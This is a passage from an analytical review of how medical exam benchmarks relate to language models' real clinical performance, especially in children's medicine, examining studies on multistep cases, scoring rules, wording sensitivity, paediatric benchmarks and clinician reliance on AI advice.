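The data are noisy, though, and noise usually pulls a correlation towards zero. The studies tested an average of 3.6 models per task. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can take only four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1). Kim and Yoon often had to guess the version of a commercial model from the study's date, and they filled in about 42% of the medical benchmark scores statistically. Their estimates of overall clinical performance put Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is hard to believe, though they warn that the Llama estimate is very uncertain. The comparisons between benchmarks mostly used 50 or more models each,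 so some of the difference between 0.79 and 0.59 is probably noise.

Two tests with no medical content predicted clinical performance almost as well as MedQA did. The correlation was 0.54 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.52 for HumanEval, a programming test. MedQA may predict clinical performance largely because it measures a model's general ability.

### Weaker ability or harder grading

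A correlation doesn't measure how far performance drops between an exam and practice. Gong, Bang and colleagues reviewed 39 medical benchmarks to estimate this drop in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (JMIR, 2025). They report that leading models score 84–90% on exam-style benchmarks, 45–69% on practice-based ones and 40–50% on safety. They conclude that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness".

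Much of this gap could come from harder cases and stricter grading. The lowest practice score, 46%, is from DiagnosisArena, which asks for an open-ended diagnosis of difficult cases from leading medical journals. Practising physicians averaged 20% on the same cases, according to the review, so 46% is little evidence that the model (o3-mini) diagnoses badly. The 60% on HealthBench is a share of rubric points, and on HealthBench Professional even doctors earned less than half of the rubric points.

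A Claude 3.5 model completed 70% of the 300 MedAgentBench tasks in a simulated record system. Physicians had drawn the tasks from hospital records, so the failures probably reflect a real weakness, at least in models of that generation.

The safety figure of 40–50% is the least reliable. Gong and colleagues attribute it to a single benchmark, but their detailed table gives an average of 54.7% on that benchmark across six models, and a note to the table gives 91.2% for a specialised medical model. The same table lists GPT-4 at 78.6% on MedQA and 72.4% on a similar Indian benchmark, both well below the 84–90% in the headline. With these figures, the gap between exam and practice scores almost disappears.

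The review describes the scores as "not directly comparable" and rates its certainty in comparisons across benchmarks as low, but it concludes that the gap is "definitive evidence" against exams. A fair test would give the same models the same cases in an exam format and in a more realistic one. There are still good reasons to expect even a model that hasn't overfitted to do worse in care than on an exam.

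### Several decisions for each patient

An exam gives a point for each question, but a patient needs several decisions to be right. The vomiting three-week-old needs someone to suspect pyloric stenosis, order the scan, check his blood salts, correct them and then refer him to a surgeon. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and the steps are independent, it gets all five right in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 59% of cases. (The resemblance to the correlation above is a coincidence.)

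Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, tested large language models on 189 cases from the Chinese medical licensing exam, each with two to four questions. They counted a case as correct only if the model answered every question correctly. They also calculated how many cases each model would get right if its errors were independent.

| Model | Questions right | Whole cases right | Predicted if errors are independent |
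|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The results are close to the prediction, so arithmetic accounts for almost all of the drop. The researchers put each question in a separate conversation, so the models could hardly have lost track of a long case. A wrong diagnosis in the first question did not carry over to the second.

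In care, a wrong diagnosis affects later decisions. A model that has wrongly diagnosed reflux won't recommend the right operation, even if it would have answered a separate exam question about that operation correctly. A physician who reviewed the cases found that 82.5% of them had questions that depended on earlier ones, so having a model answer each case's questions in one conversation could show how much an early error harms later answers.

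In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 324 simulated sessions from real hospital records, each with four requests from a physician. The model could search the record and question a simulated patient, and another AI model graded its answers against a rubric. In English, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 67.7% of single requests but passed all four requests in only 23.5% of sessions. If errors were independent, it would pass about 21% of sessions, so the need to pass every request again accounts for the drop.

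These percentages depend heavily on the pass mark. The researchers counted a request as passed if the answer met 60% of its criteria. At a pass mark of 75%, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 52.5% of requests and 8.0% of sessions. It is also unclear how many of the failures would have mattered to a patient.

These results show that a hospital can't assume a model that answers 90% of questions correctly will handle 90% of patients correctly. They don't show that models are worse than doctors, because a doctor who is right 90% of the time at each of five independent steps also gets only 59% of cases fully right. The calculation also leaves out the chance that someone catches a mistake later. If the first doctor forgets to check the patient's blood salts, an anaesthetist will probably ask about them before the operation.

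### Medication reviews on NHS records

The clearest example from real records is *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), in which an LLM system reviewed patients' medicines for safety problems. The researchers drew on the records of more than two million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. They selected patients with a wide range of complexity and medication risk, and had 277 left after excluding records with poor data.

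The system flagged every patient who had a problem, a sensitivity of 100% (95% confidence interval 98.2 to 100). It correctly cleared 83.1% of those who had none and raised a false alarm for the rest, about one in six. But it identified all the issues and the right response to each in only 46.9% of patients.

A benchmark that tested only whether the system could tell that a problem existed would have made it look close to ready. A pharmacist also needs to know what the problem is and what to do about it, and by that measure more than half of the reviews had at least one error. The researchers deliberately included complicated patients, so the system might do better with a typical mix of patients.

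The system's main weakness was in reasoning about context, not in knowledge of medicines. It was overconfident when the facts were uncertain, applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient, and made mistakes about how the health service works in practice. The leading models on LiveMedBench had much the same weakness. Exams are poorly suited to finding it because their writers usually remove any circumstances that would make the standard answer wrong.

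### Cases that arrive in pieces

Exam writers also supply the facts that settle the diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) instead gave 21 models the facts of 29 published teaching cases in stages, starting with the patient's history and symptoms and adding examination findings and test results later. At each stage, the models answered questions with several correct options. The first-stage questions asked for the differential diagnosis, or list of possible conditions.

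The models did worst at the first stage, differential diagnosis. According to HealthDay (2026), every model failed more than 80% of these questions but fewer than 40% of the final diagnosis questions. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle on a single answer too early, when a clinician would still keep several possibilities open.

The 80% failure rate on differential diagnosis sounds worse than it is, because a model failed a question unless it chose every correct option and no wrong one. A model that judges each of ten options independently, and is right 85% of the time, would still fail about 80% of questions under this rule. By ordinary accuracy, the models did about 21 percentage points worse on differential than on final diagnosis, which is still a clear weakness. Rao and colleagues did not test clinicians, who might also fail most of these questions under the same rule.

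Rao and colleagues' summary measure, PrIME-LLM, also makes differences between models look larger. The score is the area of a five-sided shape whose corners mark accuracy on each type of question, and area grows with the square of the shape's dimensions. A model with 90% accuracy on every type would score 0.81, and one with 80% would score 0.64. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, while their PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. Squaring alone therefore produces most of the wider spread, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that the score detects gaps in reasoning that accuracy misses. The two measures also rank the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.98).

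The study may understate the harm of a poor differential diagnosis. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, explains that the models received the next batch of information even if they had failed the previous stage. In care, the information that comes next depends on the differential. If pyloric stenosis is not on it, nobody orders the ultrasound, and the model never receives the result that would have made the final diagnosis easy.

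Getting facts from a patient is harder still. Gong and colleagues cite a study in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written vignettes to 62.7% when the model had to converse with the patient. In Du and colleagues' simulated sessions, all fourteen models scored lower on requests that involved interviewing the patient than on those that needed only the record, by 26.4 points on average. Some of that difference may be because the record-only requests were easier, since looking up a laboratory value is about the easiest thing a physician can request.

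### Wording that should not matter

Exam vignettes are all written in much the same neutral style, but patients and parents describe problems in many different ways. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark, tested whether these differences change a model's advice. For each case, five models made three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to be seen in person, and needed a test or referral. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the cases, changing or removing the patient's gender in some versions and making the description more emotional and colloquial, or more anxious and hesitant, in others.

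On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time, slightly ahead of the physicians' 90.5%. On the colourful rewrites, its accuracy fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma 27B never lost more than 3.6 points, although it had the lowest starting accuracy. A hospital that chose by the original score would have picked GPT-4o without learning about this weakness. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. In practice, this would mean extra visits and tests for people who could have stayed at home.

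Rewriting a case can change its clinical meaning as well as its style, since a frantic description may suggest a sicker patient. To account for this, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where most physicians gave the same advice for both versions. In those cases, GPT-4o's score fell by an average of 3.6 points across all four kinds of rewrite, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2, while the physicians' score rose by 0.8.

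The physicians' answers were stable in this second analysis partly because the researchers had selected cases on which the physicians' majority view was stable. The physicians' 90.5% on the original cases is probably inflated too, because the right answer was the majority vote of three physicians, and each physician's own vote counted toward it. GPT-4o had no vote, which makes its 91.7% more impressive. The drops for Qwen and DeepSeek are too large for these effects to explain, but all five models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may be more stable.

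### The people who use the answer

A benchmark usually tests a model alone, on a complete question, with no user who might misread the reply. Bean and colleagues tested models with users in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published in Nature Medicine in 2026. Du and colleagues summarise the trial as finding that the models performed strongly alone but did not improve users' assessments of medical problems. They take this as evidence that interaction with the user is a key barrier.

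The trial tested members of the public, not clinicians. Someone without medical training may leave out the one symptom that matters, or fail to recognise the right suggestion among several. A doctor knows that the colour of a baby's vomit is important and will usually mention it. The effect therefore can't be assumed to be the same size in a hospital.

Clinicians lose some of the benefit a model could offer. The physicians in Goh's trial scored well below GPT-4 alone. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a field trial in which clinicians fully followed the model's advice in only 19.5% of 1,000 encounters with a red alert, although an expert panel rated 92% of the outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate.

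Two models with the same benchmark score could have quite different effects on care if clinicians find one model's answers easier to check. Clinicians who know the patient can also improve on a model's advice by rejecting recommendations that don't account for the patient's circumstances.

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still useful. They are inexpensive to run, repeatable, and have tracked real progress between generations of models. Cha and colleagues gathered results from eight earlier studies of the Chinese licensing exam. GPT-3.5 scored between 36.5% and 54.7%, below the pass mark of 60%, while models from 2024 and 2025 scored above 90% in several evaluations. Some of that improvement has probably reached clinical work.

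Some of the improvement on benchmarks clearly carries over to more realistic tests. Rao and colleagues found that newer releases generally beat older ones from the same company on their staged cases, and that models built for step-by-step reasoning did better than others, even with optional reasoning settings turned off. The researchers also gave the models no access to guidelines or web searches. A hospital's tool would often have such access, so the results may understate how well current products perform.

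When a case takes several steps, raising a model's accuracy at each step above 90% produces a larger gain in the share of cases it gets fully right. An increase from 90% to 98% adds eight points to an exam score, but over five independent steps it raises the share of fully correct cases from 59% to 90%. Cha and colleagues saw the same pattern in four sizes of Qwen2.5. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy on single questions rose by 15 points, from 74.4% to 89.6%, and accuracy on whole cases rose by 28 points, from 48.1% to 76.2%.

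A low score is a sensible reason to drop a model, but a high score is less informative, partly because so many models now have one. In the sessions by Du and colleagues, several leading models from 2026 scored within about five points of one another in English, despite large differences in size and design.

Better models may narrow some parts of the gap more slowly than others. On requests that involved interviewing a patient, scores dropped by 20.6 to 26.8 points for the stronger commercial models and 22.8 to 30.5 points for smaller open ones, a modest improvement given the large difference in ability. None of the studies here tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may ask patients better questions.

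## Why exam scores say less about the care of children

Before building PediatricsMQA, Bahaj and colleagues found that widely used medical question sets contain much more material relevant to older people than to younger ones. A model can therefore score well overall despite being weak in children's medicine. If one question in ten concerns a child, a model that correctly answers 95% of the adult questions but only 70% of the children's questions would still score 92.5%.

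### What changes when the patient is a child

Adults of very different sizes usually get the same dose of a common medicine. A gram of paracetamol is 20 mg per kilogram for a 50 kg adult and 10 mg per kilogram for a 100 kg adult. For a child, the prescriber multiplies a dose per kilogram by the child's weight. At 15 mg/kg, a common single dose, an 8 kg infant needs 15 × 8 = 120 mg. The 1,000 mg adult dose would give the same infant 1,000 / 8 = 125 mg/kg, more than eight times that dose.

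Less obvious mistakes are dangerous too. An 8 kg infant weighs about 17.6 pounds. At 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, anyone who mistakes the pounds for kilograms will calculate a dose of 264 mg instead of 120 mg. Converting the dose into a volume can introduce another error, because liquid paracetamol comes in more than one strength. *Can Large Language Models Function as Qualified Pediatricians?* (Zhu, Bian and colleagues, 2025) warns that even minor errors in children's doses may have serious consequences, but it also cites research suggesting that language models can help reduce such errors.

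A multiple-choice question tests little of the work of choosing a child's dose, because it can give the weight in the right unit and list the right dose among the options. A doctor who types "paracetamol dose for a baby with a fever" has left out the weight the model needs to calculate the dose. Checking the arithmetic isn't enough, because a formulary (the standard reference for doses) also sets limits by age and caps the number of doses a day.

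Normal values and likely diagnoses also change with age. A resting heart rate of 140 beats a minute is ordinary in a newborn but alarming in an adult, and the ordinary adult rate of 70 would be worryingly slow in a newborn. A model that applied adult ranges would raise false alarms about healthy babies and miss trouble in sick ones. Pyloric stenosis, which causes forceful vomiting, typically appears in the first weeks of life, so the same symptom in a seven-year-old would suggest something else. An adult's recorded age can be a year out without much harm, but recording a vomiting baby's age as three years instead of three weeks would change the whole list of diagnoses.

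Small children can't describe their symptoms, so the history comes from a parent, who has already interpreted them. A parent who says a child "isn't keeping much down" could be describing reflux, an infection or a blockage. The doctor then retells the parent's account to the model, which is another chance to lose an important detail.

Models also have less evidence about children to learn from. Bahaj and colleagues cite a 2012 study of conditions that heavily affect children. Children bore nearly 60% of the disease burden from these conditions, but only about 12% of the drug trials focused on children. Zhu and colleagues say that adult cases dominate large collections of medical text, though they give no figures. Doctors rely on the same limited evidence, so it may weaken both their answers about children and a model's.

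### How paediatric benchmarks are built

PediatricsMQA has 3,417 text questions (one passage of the paper gives 3,401) and 2,067 questions about 634 images. The text questions extend an earlier set of 831 with material from textbooks, question banks and exams. Bahaj and colleagues wrote some questions by hand and extracted others. They then used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to paraphrase the questions and options to avoid copyright problems. They also reordered the options. These changes make it harder for a model to recognise a question by its wording, but a model that had learned the underlying textbook would still have an advantage.

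Gemini also wrote many of the image questions. For pictures from a journal of children's case reports, it wrote five questions using the image, the caption and passages from the article. Human reviewers discarded those that a reader could not answer from the picture. For skin lesions, the researchers used a template with seven possible diagnoses. Two, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, mainly affect older, sun-damaged skin, so someone who always answered "mole" would probably do well.

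Bahaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on the benchmark it had helped to write. The model came second on both the text and the image questions, so any advantage it had from helping to write them was not enough to put it first.

*PediaBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests models in Chinese on pediatric questions from licensing exams, university finals and clinical guidelines. It includes essays and case analyses as well as true-or-false, multiple-choice and pairing questions. The abstract gives a total of 6,197 questions, but the paper's breakdown adds up to 5,749. Of the 20 models, Qwen-MAX had the highest listed score, 76.2 out of 100. GPT-4o scored nearly 80, but the researchers left it out of the ranking because it also graded the free-text answers.

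That total is weighted oddly. Essays and short answers carry 56% of the points, while case analyses, which are closest to a doctor's work, carry only 5%. A true-or-false or multiple-choice question is worth half a point if more than 80% of the tested models get it right and two points if no more than 20% do. The same answers could therefore get a different score if the model were tested alongside different models.

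Zhang and colleagues also noticed that models often identified the right class of drug but confused the individual drugs within it, an error that a total score does not reveal. A paediatrician has to prescribe a particular drug, and the dose per kilogram depends on which one it is.

### PediatricsMQA scores beside MedQA scores

Bahaj and colleagues gave the same seven models several sets of text questions. MedMCQA, in the last column, comes from Indian medical entrance exams and covers all specialties.

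| Accuracy (%) | PediatricsMQA, text | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.8 | 79.8 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70.6 | 79.0 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.1 | 74.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.9 | 59.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama-Medx | 50.4 | 61.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5 | 44.9 | 43.2 |
| MedAlpaca | 31.1 | 41.7 | 37.5 |

Every model scored lower on the paediatric questions in PediatricsMQA than on MedQA, by 7.7 points on average. Bahaj and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of paediatrics. But the three best models scored only 0.2 to 2.7 points higher on MedMCQA, another general exam, than on PediatricsMQA. Many of the paediatric questions also cover specialist surgical topics, such as intestinal atresia and hepatic tumours, whereas MedQA imitates an exam for general medical graduates. The gap could come from the level of the questions as much as from the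 age of the patients.

MedQA also ranked the seven models, all of them old by late 2026, in nearly the same order as the pediatric exam. Of the 21 pairs, 20 are in the same order on both tests, and the exception is Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-Medx. A general exam therefore predicts the results of a pediatric exam quite well, at least across models that differ this much in ability.

### The claim about younger children

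The abstract of PediatricsMQA reports "dramatic performance drops in younger cohorts", but the paper's detailed results do not support this. The table below shows three of the seven text models and the two best image models.

| Accuracy (%) by age | Llama 4 Maverick, text | Gemini 2.0 Flash, text | Llama 3.1 8B, text | Gemini 2.0 Flash, images | HuatuoGPT-Vision, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
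| Before birth | 77.2 | 73.8 | 37.9 | 56.6 | 59.6 |
| Newborn (to 4 weeks) | 68.5 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 68.2 | 73.8 |
| Infant (to 1 year) | 70.0 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| 1–3 years | 66.2 | 70.7 | 41.4 | 57.8 | 73.5 |
| 3–5 years | 70.9 | 70.9 | 41.1 | 54.0 | 54.7 |
| 6–12 years | 75.0 | 70.7 | 38.1 | 58.4 | 61.8 |
| 13–18 years | 78.0 | 74.7 | 41.0 | 47.2 | 54.0 |

Average accuracy across all seven text models ranges only from 52.8% for toddlers to 58.2% for teenagers, and it is 57.3% for the youngest group, before birth. Most models show no clear linear trend with age, according to the body of the paper.

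Age may have a modest effect on the stronger models' scores. Excluding questions about unborn babies, some of which are really about pregnant women, the four best text models score 5 to 10 points higher on teenagers than on newborns. That would fit the worry about scarce data on young children. But the pattern reverses on images, where Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 21 points higher on newborns than on teenagers and HuatuoGPT-Vision scored 20 points higher. Age is probably mixed up with image type here, because the skin and eye images come from separate collections.

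Bahaj and colleagues gave no margins of error, reasoning that a model's answers would vary little between runs. But the scores also depend on which questions happen to be in each group. All seven scores for preschool children correspond to whole numbers of right answers out of 141, which suggests there were 141 questions. With that many questions, a score of 71% has a margin of error of seven to eight points either way. Most of the differences between neighbouring age groups are smaller than that.

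The results by topic are even less reliable. The paper lists pharmacology among the topics that are hard for models, but every model scored either 0% or 100% on it, which suggests that the category contains a single question. The pharmacology scores therefore don't show how well a model handles children's medicines.

### Why 90% and 0.58 are different quantities

PEDIASBench, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, covers 211 diseases in 19 paediatric subspecialties. The twelve models tested on it appear much weaker at applying medical knowledge than at recalling it. On resident-level single-answer questions, the best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored over 90%. On case reasoning, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, had a mean score of 0.58.

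The first figure is the share of questions answered correctly. The second comes from a formula:

score = 0.7 × recall + 0.3 × BERTScore

Recall is the share of the reference answer's key points that the model's answer includes. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning by using a language model to compare their words. A score of 0.58 therefore does not mean that the model solved 58% of the cases.

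The formula can score a wrong diagnosis above a correct one because it has no penalty for a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the reference answer for the vomiting boy has five key points: pyloric stenosis, an ultrasound scan, a check of the blood salts, their correction and a referral to a surgeon. An answer that gives the diagnosis, the scan and the referral has a recall of 0.6. With a BERTScore of 0.7, it scores 0.42 + 0.21 = 0.63. Another answer gives the wrong diagnosis, reflux, but mentions the other four points as precautions. Its recall is 0.8, so with the same BERTScore it scores 0.56 + 0.21 = 0.77.

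Zhu and colleagues also asked the models to answer briefly and turned off optional reasoning modes. A brief answer can be correct and still miss several key points. No doctors took the test, so nobody knows whether a good paediatrician would score 0.58 or 0.9.

Another part of PEDIASBench shows how much a model's result can depend on the scoring rule. On questions with several correct options, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 44% exactly right but had an F1 score of 0.87. F1 combines precision, the share of chosen options that are right, with recall, the share of right options that the model chose. If A, B and C are right and a model picks only A and B, its answer counts as wrong when accuracy is measured but gets an F1 of 0.8.

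Comparisons within one format are safer. Qwen3-235B-A22B still scored 88.75% on single-answer questions meant for senior paediatricians, so its score dropped only slightly on harder exam questions of the same kind. The models may well be worse at case reasoning than at exams, as Zhu and colleagues conclude, but the gap between 90% and 0.58 can't establish that.

The case scores for single diseases need even more caution. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.92 on gastro-oesophageal reflux, but PEDIASBench has only about two case questions per disease. A model that does well on cases of reflux may still suggest reflux for a baby with pyloric stenosis.

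### A 98.1% score on board-preparation questions

The highest score in this literature comes from practice questions for the American paediatric board exam. *Performance of DeepSeek and GPT Models on Pediatric Board Preparation Questions* (Mansoor, Ibrahim and Hamide, 2025) tested three models on 266 of these questions in February 2025. DeepSeek-R1 got 261 right (98.1%), ChatGPT-4.5 got 257 (96.6%) and ChatGPT-4 got 220 (82.7%). The difference between the top two could easily be due to chance.

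Progress has been fast. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which ChatGPT-3.5 correctly answered only 46% of 936 questions on newborn medicine, though the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty.

Mansoor and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the share of doctors who pass the real exam at the first attempt, which is usually 80% to 89%. This compares the share of questions the model answered correctly with the share of candidates who passed, a difference they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. The pass mark is thought to be about 70% of questions, and successful candidates average over 80%. DeepSeek-R1 almost certainly beat a typical candidate on these questions, but the pass rate doesn't show by how much.

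The models' mistakes are more informative than the comparison. Of ChatGPT-4's 46 errors, ten concerned medication doses and nine concerned growth measurements, where children clearly differ from adults. ChatGPT-4.5 made two errors on doses and one on growth. DeepSeek-R1 made none on either, and its five errors all concerned metabolic disorders and rare genetic syndromes. So the best models may already have learned the parts of children's medicine that exam questions can test.

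The questions had no images, and they supplied all the facts and a list of possible answers. They are behind a subscription, so the models are less likely to have trained on the exact text, but Mansoor and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen similar questions.

Models score much lower on other paediatric exams, mostly because researchers tested smaller models or used more specialised questions. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models in Answering Pediatric Critical Care* (Chanci, Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models on intensive-care questions. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 78%, about the same as two doctors training in the specialty, who scored 73.9% and 81.5%. The models were weak at calculations, which would matter a great deal for doses and fluids, but only five questions tested this.

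*Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (D'Amario and colleagues, 2026) tested six small medical models on 91 questions about children's hormone disorders. The best, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, scored 35%, compared with 20% for blind guessing. After a slight rewording of the instructions, it still scored 35% but gave the same answer to only 64% of the questions. Repeating a question didn't reliably expose errors because models often repeated the same wrong answer, so a clinician who gets the same reply twice has learned little about whether it is right.

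### Models and doctors on real children's cases

Researchers have also tested models on the cases of real patients, and recent models have done well. In an early test, published in JAMA Pediatrics in 2024, Barile and colleagues tried ChatGPT on paediatric case studies. Their test is now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the one they used.

A 2026 study from Hospital Sant Joan de Déu in Barcelona compared four models, all now old, with 78 clinicians on 50 real cases, half of them rare diseases. According to Contemporary Pediatrics' *AI tools enhance pediatric diagnostic accuracy* (2026), o1-preview put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of attempts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 59%, compared with 48.2% for the clinicians. GPT-4o did less well, and DxGPT, a diagnostic tool using GPT-4, came last of the four.

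The study reports o1-preview's advantage as an odds ratio of 2.99, which is easy to misread as three times the accuracy. The lead was about 12 percentage points, and the raw percentages give an odds ratio of only 1.6, so the published figure presumably includes a statistical adjustment. The advantage was largest for rare diseases, where clinicians most need suggestions, but even o1-preview ranked the correct rare disease first only half the time.

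Contemporary Pediatrics reports the highest accuracy, 94.3%, for o1-preview used together with human expertise and fuller clinical information. This was a "union" accuracy, which normally counts a case as solved if either the model or the clinician had the diagnosis. It is the most a team could achieve, and only if the clinician recognised the right answer whenever the two disagreed. The experiments on reliance show that clinicians often fail to do this.

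The clinicians also rated DxGPT's help at 3.9 out of 5, and at 4.1 for rare diseases, although it was the least accurate of the four models. This suggests that a hospital shouldn't choose a tool by how much its staff like it. The ratings don't prove that the clinicians' trust was misplaced, because a list of suggestions can be useful even when the first is wrong.

*Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department* (Del Monte, Barolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison in Turin. The researchers turned the records of 80 children into vignettes and asked five models and 23 physicians for a main diagnosis and two alternatives. A correct main diagnosis earned one point, and imprecise or lower-ranked answers earned partial credit.

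| | Score out of 80 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.5 |
| Final-year paediatric residents | 64.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.8 |
| Paediatric emergency physicians | 60.9 |
| ChatGPT-4o mini | 56.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.5 |
| Final-year emergency medicine residents | 44.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.8 |

The doctors' figures are averages from the main text, and those in the abstract differ slightly. GPT-4o got only four cases completely wrong, and its advantage over the paediatric emergency physicians was largest on the hardest cases.

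Some features of the study favoured the models. The physicians could not look anything up or consult a colleague, as they would at work. The two investigators who wrote the vignettes also graded the answers. They left out injuries and cases in which the diagnosis depended mainly on laboratory tests or scans, so the vomiting boy, who needs an ultrasound, might have been excluded. In addition, someone had already examined each child and decided which findings to write down. Even so, the 80 cases came from one department's own records, so they match its work much more closely than a textbook quiz does.

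The emergency medicine residents' low score matters for over-reliance. These doctors will see many sick children during their careers, and GPT-4o was right far more often than they were on these cases. By the break-even formula, they would gain the most from a good model and lose the least from its errors, but they would also find those errors the hardest to spot. Accepting answers uncritically from Llama 3 8B, which scored below them, would probably have lowered their accuracy.

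A newer study, *Large Language Models as Decision Support Tools in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* (Feiner, Castle and colleagues, 2026), found that diagnostic accuracy varied by product. In October 2025, it tested seven products on 25 complex or rare children's emergencies. Claude diagnosed 96% correctly, Microsoft Copilot 92%, Perplexity 88% and Gemini 80%. The other three, which by elimination were ChatGPT, DeepSeek and OpenEvidence, scored between 72% and 76%. DeepSeek's R1 model had topped the board-preparation test eight months earlier, although the newer study may have used a different version. Each case is worth four percentage points, so first and last place differ by only six cases. The conference abstract reports no scores for doctors on the same cases.

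### From adult records to newborn records

Distribution shift is easiest to see when researchers train a model on data from adults and test it on data from children. Karacan, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multidisciplinary Summarization of Hospital Stays*, trained two Llama models to sort each sentence in adult intensive care notes under the right heading, such as "history of present illness", as a step towards better summaries. They then tested the models on summaries from a neonatal intensive care unit.

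They measured performance with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual headings, so rare headings count as much as common ones.

| Macro F1 | Adult notes, after training | Newborn summaries, before training on adult notes | Newborn summaries, after that training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The two models looked excellent on adult notes, with almost equal scores. Both did far worse on newborn summaries. Training on adult notes had raised the larger model's score there by seven points but had not helped the smaller model.

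The patients' age is only one possible reason for the fall. The adult notes had 17 headings. The newborn summaries had 25, which only partly overlapped with those 17 and included narrower ones such as feeding and family matters, so the models had to use some headings they had never trained on. The newborn test also had only 227 sentences from three summaries, and Karacan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in their comparison. The experiment can't separate the effect of newborn medicine from that of the new headings. But a hospital that moved such a tool to its neonatal unit would face both changes, and it couldn't have predicted a fall from the score on adult notes.

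Few studies cover the youngest patients. A scoping review (a survey of the research on a subject) published in JAMA Network Open in March 2026 found 40 studies of language models applied to children's clinical text. According to AJMC's *LLMs Show Promise in Pediatric Care but Need More Safety, Efficacy Research* (2026), 24 of the 40 did not specify age subgroups, and only nine included children from birth to five. Normal values and doses change fastest in those years, so a result for "children" that comes mostly from teenagers may help a doctor who treats babies little more than a result for adults would.

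The studies also focused more on diagnosis than on treatment, whereas clinicians ask OpenEvidence more about treatment. Of the 40 studies, 24 covered diagnostic support and seven covered treatment planning. Treatment is also where an error in a child's weight causes harm. The review included studies only up to July 2025, so it misses the newest models, and it excluded most research on patients of mixed ages.

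### How paediatricians treat AI answers

There is very little direct evidence on whether paediatricians over-rely on language models. The closest is a trial at Haseki Training and Research Hospital in Istanbul, which Decentrialz's *Comparing Artificial Intelligence and Physicians* lists as completed. According to the trial summary on Syfrah, about 30 paediatric specialists work through vignettes about children in a single session. Half answer each vignette once. The others answer, rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and see suggestions from five unnamed AI tools, then can keep or change their answer.

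Like Küper's experiment with dermatologists, this design can count both over-reliance and under-reliance. The trial also grades the tools on medication doses, which most paediatric studies leave out.

The trial will still be a limited guide to ordinary practice. Like Küper's dermatologists, the specialists commit to an answer first, which may make them harder to sway. They also see five suggestions at once, so when the tools disagree, they know at least one is wrong. Someone using a single chatbot gets no such warning. If all five agree on a wrong answer, the pressure to accept it could be unusually strong. About 15 doctors will see the suggestions, and the trial's main aim is to measure the tools, so it may record few harmful changes of mind.

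The X-ray study from a children's emergency department did measure reliance, but with inexperienced residents and an image-recognition system.

The rest is inference from experiments outside paediatrics. In Qazi's experiment, planted errors misled physicians despite their AI training, and there is no obvious reason why paediatricians would be immune.

Dratsch's mammography experiment suggests how a model could mislead doctors about children in particular. Sánchez explains that the first ten suggestions were always right, to establish the system's credibility, and the wrong ones came later. When the suggestion was wrong, moderately experienced radiologists did almost as badly as beginners, grading only 24.8% of images correctly.

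Something similar could happen to an emergency doctor outside an experiment. She uses a model for adult patients for months and finds it reliable. When a sick baby arrives, she trusts the model just as much, although she has no experience of how well it handles babies. If its answers about infants are worse, she will over-rely on it even though she is as careful as before. No study has tested this directly, and the strongest current models may be good enough with infants to justify her trust.

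Paediatric specialists may be better protected because they calculate doses by weight every day. An answer of one gram for an 8 kg infant would probably look absurd to them, and a pharmacist or prescribing software may catch what they miss. A wrong but plausible diagnosis is harder to reject, because no single calculation can disprove it. A planted-error trial could compare these cases by giving paediatricians and emergency doctors the same children's vignettes, with some errors in the dose and others in the diagnosis.

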